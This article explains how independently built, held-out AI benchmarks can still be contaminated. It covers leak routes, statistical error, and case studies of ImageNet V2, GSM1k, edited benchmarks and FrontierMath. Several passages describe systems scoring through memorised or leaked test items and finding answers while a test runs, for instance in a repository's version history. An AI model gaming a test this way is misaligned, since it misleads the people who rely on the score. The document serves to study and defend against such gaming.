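# Held-out AI benchmarks built by independent parties, and how they can still be contaminated

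## What a held-out test is and how it can leak

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. A held-out benchmark is one whose questions the developers of the tested system have not seen. The questions are held out because, as in any exam, someone who has seen them in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and nobody can tell this from the marks alone. Developers train AI models on text from the public web, so a test posted there may well be in the training data.

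Suppose a hospital pharmacist writes 100 questions about drug interactions to test a language model she has never used. She adds the right answer and a marking rule to each question. A question with its means of scoring is an *item*, and her 100 items make up an *item bank*. She gives the bank to a university office for safekeeping. On the day of the test, a computer picks 50 items at random, and this selection is the *draw*. A testing group then starts the *harness*, a program that gives the model the 50 questions and any tools the rules allow, such as a calculator, and collects the answers. The model together with its tools is the *system under test*. It gets 25 questions right, so its score is 50 per cent.

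### Four roles, and what independence means in each

The pharmacist is the *item author*. The university office is the *custodian*, which stores the items and decides who may see them. The testing group runs the test, and the company that built the model is the *developer*. One organisation often fills several of these roles, so a test described as "independent" may have independent authors without being run independently.

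An independent item author writes without access to the system and has no stake in the result. If an author tries out drafts on one model and keeps the questions it fails, the test will be harder for that model than for its rivals. The custodian must be able to refuse a developer who asks to see the items. Whoever runs the test must be free to choose the settings, repeat the run and publish a bad result without asking permission. The developer cannot be independent of its own product, but it must not see the items or change the system once it could know which items have been drawn.

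An outsider who writes a test's questions but cannot run the model has to rely on someone else for the score. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and access to the models. They add that evaluators must also be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record documents no model run by Kenya. Among the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the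 infrastructure reached partial independence at most. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there were only twelve cases and the people who rated them had also devised the rating.

Evaluators who hope for another contract from a developer also have a financial reason to soften their findings. Outside evaluations of the leading models typically take place when the developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The safeguards in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) include rotating evaluators between successive reviews and requiring a waiting period before they may join a developer they have assessed, modeled on rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing.

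In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that separates most of the roles. Outside data providers submit unpublished datasets, each with a task attached, and developers submit models; the first round was planned for August (Defense One, 2026). Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), the agency tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment, so it is both custodian and test runner. Developers have no access to the datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

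### Seeds, commitments and salts

A computer's "random" pick usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, the *seed*, into a long run of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same run, and therefore the same 50 items. An outsider who knows the seed and the procedure can check the draw by repeating it. But a developer who learns the seed before the test, and has the bank or the program that generates the items, can work out which items will be on it.

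A *commitment* lets the custodian prove later that nobody altered the bank. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. The custodian publishes the hash before the test and the file afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged, though a match doesn't show that nobody read the file beforehand.

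Predictable data also need a *salt*, a secret random value that the custodian mixes into the data before hashing. If the committed file held only the answer to one multiple-choice question, a reader could hash A, B, C and D in turn and see which matched the published hash. With a salt, the reader would have to guess the salt too. The custodian reveals the salt together with the data.

### Five routes for the answers

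*Contamination* means that information about the answers reaches the system by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies these routes by whether the information arrived in training or during the test and, if it arrived in training, by what it was about.

Contamination is *direct* when the training data includes the test items themselves, usually because a developer's web crawl has collected a published test. Holding the items out prevents this. Searching the training data for matching strings of words is a weaker defence because it misses reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

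In *derivative* contamination, the test item never leaked, but its author wrote it from public material. One example is a private test in clinical genomics whose items come from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene went with which patient. The pharmacist's test has the same problem if she took its drug interactions from a public reference book and wants to know whether the model can work out interactions it has never met. If she only wants to know whether the model has learned what is in the book, training on it counts as legitimate study.

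*Temporal* contamination occurs when a model's training data include the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a test item may require a model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease. If the model's training data run past the date of the discovery, it can recall the answer instead of predicting it. A search for overlapping text will not detect this, because the item's wording is new.

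In *distributional* contamination, the model has learned the pattern of the test questions. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues propose that testers choose a set of such harmless changes in advance and report the score with and without them. A developer can cause this kind of contamination without seeing a single test item. In a *design leak*, someone learns the test's format, templates, difficulty or scoring, and can then produce any number of practice questions like the real ones.

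The last route is *acquired* contamination, which can happen only while the test is running. The system finds the answer as it works, for instance in the version history of the software it has to repair. Whether this happens depends on the particular system, the harness and the day of the run, so a benchmark's developer cannot guarantee in advance that it won't.

They argue from this list that a private test set closes only the direct route, because keeping the items secret does nothing about public source material, events that have since become known, or familiar templates. This is slightly too strong for acquired answers. Secrecy does remove one way of acquiring them, since a system cannot find an answer key on the web if it was never posted there. But a system could still find a key stored somewhere near the harness, and one with a search tool could still consult the public sources.

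Renaud de la Gueronniere and Alexander Borodetskiy took a much more optimistic view in an informal session they hosted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in April 2026. They made the case for private-only evaluation, in which test owners never release their tests, run them under controlled conditions and keep refreshing them. In their abstract, they argue that "contamination becomes impossible by design" if a model cannot train against a benchmark it has never seen.

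The disagreement is about what counts as contamination. The abstract treats it as training on the test, which makes its conclusion true almost by definition. Angulo and colleagues count any answer information that bypasses the claimed ability, and under their definition four routes remain. Their definition is more useful for anyone relying on the score, because an answer remembered from a case report inflates it just as much as one remembered from the test. The "never seen" condition is also hard to satisfy, because when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the questions reach those servers the first time anyone tests it. Angulo and colleagues quote an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in this way, by evaluating closed models through their web interfaces. NIST's road map makes a weaker claim than the conference abstract, namely that sequestering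 mitigates the risk.

### How much evaluators disclose

To find out whether published scores include this information, Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents: twelve system cards (the reports developers issue with new models), twenty benchmark papers chosen from 135 candidates by a seeded random draw, and nine third-party reports. Two coders from outside the team found the first capability score in each document. They then marked eight points, five of which were the routes of contamination, as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable.

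None of the 38 documents that stayed in the analysis covered all five contamination routes. Five per cent fully reported a control against direct contamination, 8 per cent each against temporal and distributional contamination, and none against derivative contamination. Of the 21 documents where the system had any channel to the outside, one (5 per cent) fully reported a control against acquired contamination. No system card got full marks on any of the eight points.

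The two coders often disagreed. The audit measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa on the individual points ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, whereas it was 0.84 between one coder's first and second markings of the same five documents. The low values are partly an artefact, because kappa drops towards zero when nearly every mark is "absent", even if the coders mostly match. On derivative contamination, for example, they gave the same mark 79 per cent of the time. The disagreement over acquired contamination was real, and more than half of the disputes that remained after a clarification were about whether the category applied to the document at all.

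An author of the paper settled the disputed marks, which greatly affects some of the percentages. The share of documents that report controls on acquired answers could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per cent, depending on whose marks are used. The headline finding is less sensitive to these decisions. Neither coder gave full marks for derivative contamination to any document they both assessed, so none of those documents could have fully covered all five routes, however the disputes were settled. The audit does not test whether the disclosures are true or whether five categories are enough. It is also not a census of the field, since 21 of the 41 documents come from seven organisations.

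### What leaked copies do to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a direct leak does. They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. The models ranged across five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. The total amount of text was fixed for each model size, so each added copy replaced ordinary web text.

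With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2 per cent of the training data, far more than a stray web page would contribute. The gain came purely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to practically zero. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random, had a similar effect. At 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40.

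The leak showed up much earlier in another measure, the *loss*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the official solutions with the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing effort spent on training, R is the number of copies, and C₀ and α describe how fast the loss falls as C grows. E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing. For clean training data they estimated a floor of 3.594, and at 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost all the models that had seen even a single copy were already below the clean floor. On this estimate, one copy bought something that no amount of clean training could buy. The estimate stretches a curve from five small models out to infinity, however, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves note that it may conflict with earlier work which called word-for-word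 memorisation after one exposure an illusion.

The experiment also used only one benchmark and one type of model, and trained a single model for each combination of model size and number of copies. The clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment cannot show how much a leak would raise the score of a model that is already good at mathematics. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, so the threshold of 100 copies is a poor guide to any commercial model. Whatever the threshold, I think the results show that an unremarkable score does not prove the test stayed secret, and that rewriting the test items is a better check than looking for suspiciously high scores.

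### Sampling error and bias

Even on an unleaked test, a model's score depends partly on luck. With a different draw of 50 questions, the pharmacist's model might have got 22 right, or 29. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider set of similar questions, which is usually what people mean when they say a model is good at something.

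The *standard error* is the typical size of the miss that comes from the chance choice of items. For generalized accuracy, NIST gives it as the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, where n is the number of items. If every item scores 1 or 0 and the system gets a proportion p of them right, this becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model answers half of 50 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 36 to 64 per cent. If a rival model scored 60 per cent on its own draw of 50 items, that would not show it was better, because the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points.

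If the pharmacist cares only about her own 100 items, the uncertainty is smaller because the draw already covered half of them. The standard error is then multiplied by √((100 − 50)/(100 − 1)), which reduces it to about 5 points, provided the model answers a given question the same way each time.

Quadrupling the number of items halves the error, which is 3.5 points with 200 items and 0.7 points with 5,000. The formula assumes that the items are a random sample of the subject, but drawing items at random from a bank guarantees only a random sample of that bank.

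Suppose the pharmacist works on an adult ward and wrote no questions about children, although these make up a fifth of the subject. If the model gets 50 per cent of adult questions right and 10 per cent of those about children, its accuracy on the whole subject is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent, but it will score about 50 per cent on her bank. This 8-point error is *bias*. It equals the missing share multiplied by the difference in accuracy, 0.2 × (50 − 10), so drawing more items from the bank does not reduce it. Leaked items cause the same kind of bias: if the model has memorised a tenth of the bank and gets half of the rest right, it will score about 55 per cent however many items the computer draws.

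A larger draw can mislead the reader more. With 50 items, the interval from 36 to 64 contains the true figure of 42. With 5,000 items from an equally one-sided bank, the interval would run from 48.6 to 51.4, which looks far more precise but excludes the true figure. Somebody has to write questions about children to bring the estimate closer to 42.

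## ImageNet V2 and GSM1k, new tests written to match old ones

In two well-known studies, researchers tried to build a new test that covered the same material as an existing public benchmark. They repeated the procedure used to create the benchmark, then gave existing models the new items. A model that scores lower on the new test may have *overfitted* the old one, meaning that it became good at those particular items and not at the subject.

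ImageNet V2 appeared in 2019 and tested the image classifiers of that decade. GSM1k appeared in 2024 and tested language models that developers have since replaced. Researchers still use the method of writing a new test to match an old one, but later work has changed how to interpret both results.

### Three parts of a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts. Let S be the old test and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the wider populations of items from which the two tests come, and let L be a model's error rate. Then

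L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*. It measures how much better a model does on the old items than on similar ones because its developers tuned it on the old items or, in the extreme case, trained it on them. The middle bracket is the *distribution gap*, which appears if the new items are harder or easier on the whole. The last bracket is sampling error, which depends on which new items happened to be drawn. With 10,000 new items, it stays within about one percentage point in either direction at 95 per cent confidence.

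The experiment measures only the total on the left-hand side. A large drop could therefore come from overfitting or from harder items, and the researchers need further evidence to tell which.

### ImageNet V2

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier has to name what each one shows. Its makers searched Flickr and other sites for pictures of each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that matched. Researchers developed and tested their models on the same public photographs for most of a decade, so overfitting seemed likely.

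Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and closely followed the original instructions to workers. In each task, workers saw a category and a grid of 48 photographs, and selected those that belonged. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. A photograph that everyone selects is usually a plain, typical example, while one that half of the workers don't select may be confusing or wrongly labelled. The grids also included some of the original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure old and new on the same scale.

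ImageNet V2 has three versions, each with ten photographs per category chosen from the same pool of candidates. The photographs in the original test had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version | Photographs chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
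| Threshold0.7 | Ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers checked all three versions by hand and removed wrong labels, so each is a defensible test of the same skill. Yet the average score varied by 14 points across the versions. That is about the full range of scores among the convolutional networks (the standard image models at the time) that came after AlexNet, an early and influential one. Someone who had built only TopImages would have reported that models did better on new photographs than on the old ones.

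The headline result comes from MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original. Models lost between 11 and 14 points on it, and the best of them fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The ranking hardly changed. The top model slipped to third place, the one in fourth place rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line described the relation between the two scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

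On this line, a model that scores 70 per cent on the old test gets 57.5 on the new one, and a model that scores 80 gets 68.6, so a gain of ten points on the old photographs corresponds to a gain of about eleven on the new ones. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against overfitting. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old photographs, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost slightly less than earlier models.

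Harder photographs would explain the pattern better, and a simple model of test difficulty shows why. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the photographs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under the assumptions that Recht and colleagues chose, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Raising μ lowers every score, but the classifier with more skill stays ahead. The evidence does leave room for one kind of overfitting. If years of tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would look just as they do.

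The developers of these models could not have known anything about the new photographs, because the team tested methods and models that others had already published. The team then released the photographs and its code, so ImageNet V2 is not a held-out test for any model trained since.

### Why the new photographs were harder than they looked

The new photographs were much harder than the old ones, even though the two sets were matched on selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph. The errors in these estimates average out to zero over all the photographs, but not over a set chosen using the estimates.

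Suppose, with invented numbers, that every photograph is either clear or murky, and that each worker selects a clear one with a probability of 90 per cent and a murky one with a probability of 60 per cent. The old test has already been filtered, and 900 of its 1,000 photographs are clear. Among 1,000 unfiltered photographs from Flickr, only 100 are clear. Ten workers look at every photograph, and the new test replaces the old photographs that got exactly nine votes with Flickr photographs that also got nine.

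The chance of getting exactly nine votes is 38.7 per cent for a clear photograph (10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1) and 4.0 per cent for a murky one (10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4). In the old test, about 349 clear photographs and 4 murky ones get nine votes, so 99 per cent of the photographs with nine votes are clear. The Flickr pool has so many murky photographs that about 36 of them get nine votes, along with about 39 clear ones, so only 52 per cent of the matches are clear.

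A classifier that gets 80 per cent of clear photographs right and 50 per cent of murky ones would score 79.7 per cent on the old nine-vote photographs and 65.5 per cent on their replacements, a drop of 14 points even though it never saw either set. The mistake can't be found from the votes already collected, since every photograph has nine. It would show up if ten new workers judged the photographs, because they would give the old ones 9.0 votes on average and the replacements 7.5.

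Engstrom and colleagues used a simplified model in which two numbers, α and β, describe how selection frequencies vary in the unfiltered pool of Flickr photographs. With n workers per photograph, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test has the selection frequencies of the old test, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the share that matches the unfiltered pool is 4/14, or 29 per cent, with ten workers and 9 per cent with forty. In this model, hiring more workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it.

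Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each photograph in ImageNet V2 and in a sample of the original. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the originals and 80.7 per cent for the new photographs. In the 2019 measurement, the new photographs had scored higher, by 73 per cent to 71. Engstrom and colleagues had paid their workers more and screened them, which might explain part of this reversal, so they also reanalysed the votes from 2019. They found two effects that noisy matching predicts. Matching with five workers' votes instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points. When they chose photographs by the votes of five workers, the selection frequency among the remaining workers was 2 to 3 points lower.

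Finally, the researchers estimated how large the drop would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new photographs by the 40 workers' votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because those votes are noisy, they also applied the jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, and got 4.6. Their preferred method fits explicit curves to the unobserved true frequencies and leaves a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, about 8 of the original 12 points came from treating photographs with different selection frequencies as if they matched. The exact figure depends on the curves they chose, but even the simplest of the three methods removes half of the drop.

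The correction also weakens one of the arguments from 2019. The slope of the line between old and new scores falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models therefore no longer clearly gain more on the new photographs than on the old, though they don't clearly gain less either, as they would if they were overfitting. The remaining 3.6-point gap may include some overfitting, or it may reflect changing standards among workers, since the original photographs had satisfied two groups of workers several years apart and the new ones had to satisfy only the later group.

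The error arose without a leak or carelessness, and a random draw from the new photographs would have reproduced it in full. The same error can occur when an author splits a bank of test items into several hidden sets meant to be equally difficult. An author can detect it by matching the sets on one group's judgements and then checking the match with a second group's.

### GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024, the top models were scoring over 95 per cent on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wanted to know how much of this was memory. The company hired people to write GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems.

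GSM1k's writers lived in the United States and earned 20 to 25 dollars an hour. They saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote a new one of similar difficulty that could be solved using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They were not allowed to reword the examples or to use chatbots or other language models, and Scale AI warned that it might remove anyone caught breaking these rules. A chatbot could have reproduced a problem from its training data, giving the new test the same weakness as the old one.

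Zhang and colleagues matched difficulty mainly by the number of steps in the solution. They estimated this number for each GSM8k problem by counting the marked calculations in its published answer, then asked annotators to write new problems with step counts in the same proportions. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. Because models tend to make mistakes with large numbers, the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

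Three checks suggested that the match was good, but none was very sensitive. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, with standard deviations of about 1. If 14 people took each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, so this check could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. The team also tested two language models trained on text from before GSM8k existed, and found little difference. But one was GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1 per cent of either set, so its score could hardly have been lower on GSM1k.

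The table shows the range of drops from GSM8k to GSM1k within each model family, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model did better on the new problems. The standard prompt put five worked examples from GSM8k's training set before each question. The alternative prompt used examples from other sources and a slightly different answer format.

| Family | Models | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
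|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | −1.2 to 0.3 | −1.2 to −0.8 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7 per cent on GSM8k to 35.7 per cent on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent pattern of overfitting in the Phi and Mistral families and little or none in the leading models of the time. Even the models that dropped most could solve many of the new problems; Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got half of GSM1k right.

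Small drops in the table may be due to chance. With about 1,300 old and 1,200 new problems, the standard error of the difference is 2 points for a model that gets half of them right, and 1.2 points for one that gets 90 per cent. The results also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math, a small mathematics model, scored 19 per cent on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 3 points more on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt it scored 76 per cent on GSM8k and 6 points less on GSM1k, one of the largest drops in the study. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if its form doesn't match the examples, which probably explains the low score with the standard prompt. The standard results alone would have shown no sign of overfitting in this model.

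### Memory, style or difficulty

Harder items explain the drop in scores less well for GSM1k than for ImageNet V2. The harder photographs in ImageNet V2 lowered every classifier's score by a similar amount, but on GSM1k, models with similar scores on the old test fell by different amounts. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained further on mathematics, fell from 82.6 to 75.4 per cent, while Llama-3-70B fell from 81.7 to 80.6. A harder test should have lowered both scores by similar amounts, so something about the old test seems to have favoured Math-Shepherd.

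To test whether memorization explained the drop in scores from GSM8k to GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues measured the per-character probability each model assigns to the text of the GSM8k test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign GSM8k a higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a much stronger link than the analysis section supports, since squaring a correlation of 0.36 gives only 0.13.

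The exceptions to this trend are more informative than the trend itself. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest probability to GSM8k and its instruction-trained version assigned the highest, yet their scores dropped by almost the same amount. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a great deal, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers trained it with synthetic data on the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data leaked correct reasoning even if the problems themselves never leaked. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contain a few GSM8k problems. Developers can also overfit a test without leaking it, by collecting training data that resemble it or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

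GSM1k matches GSM8k on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how fast people solve the problems, but the two may still differ in other things that affect difficulty, such as vocabulary, the order in which a problem gives its facts, or how often it includes a number that the solver doesn't need. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls a set like GSM1k a "commissioned twin" and points out that the comparison is fair only if nobody could tell from the text alone which set an item came from. GSM1k comes close to that standard but may not meet it. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) examined the 50 problems that Scale AI had published, and one of its statistical tests found a small but significant difference from GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues also describe the two sets as highly similar but not identically distributed. A drop of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence of contamination,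 but a 6-point gap on GSM1k between two models with the same GSM8k score is harder to attribute to imperfect matching.

A new test that closely matches an old one also shares its style, so comparing scores on the two cannot reveal distributional contamination. A model trained on problems in the style of GSM8k will do better on both tests, and the comparison will show no drop. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, measured how large such an effect can be on MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a search model has to find the document that restates a given mathematics problem. A language model wrote the restatements from a fixed, published prompt.

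They trained two copies of a small search model on 6,145 examples each. The first copy learned from examples that another company's language model wrote using the benchmark's own prompt, and the second from examples that algebra software produced and verified. On the easiest level of the benchmark, the first copy ranked the right document at the top 62 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the second. Leaked items explained only about 1 point of this 45-point gap. Half to two thirds of the gap came from training on any text written by a language model, and 15 to 25 points appeared only when that text was written with the benchmark's own prompt. On problems that people had printed in two languages, the first copy's lead shrank to 10 points, and both copies did worse than the model did before this training. A new test written with the same prompt would have inflated the score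 again.

GSM1k's secrecy was limited. To test commercial models, Scale AI had to send the questions to their developers' servers, and it assumed that developers don't usually train on such traffic. It kept back a few finished problems that it never sent to anyone, in case the others leaked. It also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent.

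The finding that leading models showed little overfitting applies only to one arithmetic test and the models available in mid-2024. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models (the raw models that developers and researchers train further) reproduce whole test questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

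### Editing the old questions

GSM1k cost about 180,000 dollars, or roughly 150 dollars for each problem in the final test. A cheaper remedy is to alter the public items so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Some researchers reword questions or shuffle the answer options, and *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns GSM8k problems into templates that generate many variants. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 ways of altering items. Sixteen keep the meaning of the question, for example by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or translating it into Chinese. The other four have a language model write a new question based on the old one.

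The researchers needed models that had certainly not been trained on the tests, so that they could contaminate the models on purpose and compare the results. They checked 14 candidates with three methods for detecting contamination and kept the 10 that passed on all five benchmarks. They then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. In the mild version, they included the test once among 20,000 other examples, as might happen by accident. In the intensive version, they trained the model only on the test, three times, as a developer might do to cheat.

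Earlier studies had judged an edit by whether it brought the contaminated model's accuracy back to the honest level. Sun and colleagues object that two equal scores can hide different answers. A model that gets questions 1 and 2 right out of five and one that gets 4 and 5 right both score 40 per cent, but they agree on only one question. So the researchers compared results question by question. Let R(M, D) be the list of right and wrong marks that a clean model M gets on the original test D. Let D* be the edited test, let M⁺ be the model after contamination with D, and let H be the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then

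fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D*)),

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D*), R(M⁺, D*)).

An edit has high fidelity if it leaves a clean model's results unchanged, and high resistance if having seen the original test makes no difference on the edited one. The unedited test has a fidelity of 1 by definition, so an edit is worth making only if it adds resistance without losing much fidelity. The table shows four cases on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

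| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors added | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions testing recall of the same topics | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Sun and colleagues found that light edits to a benchmark gave almost no protection against contamination. None of the 16 methods that keep the meaning of the questions was significantly more resistant than the unedited test on all five benchmarks. The four methods that write new questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where they were tried, but they had low fidelity, meaning that they changed what the test measured. The researchers conclude that no existing method does well on both resistance and fidelity.

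The results on RepliQA, a test about invented people and places, look like an exception. Translating the test into Chinese raised resistance to mild contamination from 0.71 to 0.97, with a fidelity of 0.96. But the high fidelity may not mean much. Every method had a fidelity above 0.95 on RepliQA, probably because clean models could answer very few questions about invented facts, however they were worded.

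The verdict also depends on whether a new test is meant to reword old questions or replace them. Fidelity measures how often a model gets the same result on an edited question as on the original, which suits reworded questions but is too strict for new ones. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly on both an old test and an equally good new one, and pair the questions at random. The results will agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the pairs. A perfect replacement for the old test would therefore have a fidelity of 0.58, lower than that of any method in the study. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity doesn't prove a test is bad, and treat it as a sign that someone should check the questions.

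The finding about light edits is harder to dismiss, and it qualifies what Schaeffer and colleagues found about rewording with their much smaller models. Sun and colleagues contaminated models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and these models kept much of their gain from the leak when the questions were reworded. Rewording can therefore reveal that a model has only memorized a text, but a good score on reworded questions doesn't show that a larger model is uncontaminated.

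Heavier edits can also invalidate a question. One original item asked at what age people can vote. The combined edit added a passage about democracy and restricted the question to the United States, which made the stored answer wrong. A person who reads every edited question would catch such mistakes, but paying for that review uses up much of the money that editing saves.

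## FrontierMath, a mathematics test funded by a company it measures

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems it had commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI, whose models Epoch tests on FrontierMath, paid for the work, owns the original problems and has the answers to most of them.

The original set has 300 problems in three tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, they range from undergraduate work to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. Professors and postdocs later wrote the 50 problems of Tier 4 as short research projects. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published twelve of the problems as examples and keeps the rest private.

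A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reports that contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were not allowed to email problems or write them up in online editors. A commenter there cited job advertisements that offered 300 to 1,000 dollars a problem, two to seven times what a GSM1k problem cost.

### Answers that a program can check

FrontierMath problems require a final answer, often a whole number or a formula, because only an expert can mark a research-level proof. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that must return the answer within 30 seconds. The model can run code while it works, and the testing software stops it after a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Nobody has to read the reasoning, so Epoch can test many models cheaply and the marks don't depend on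 a referee's judgement.

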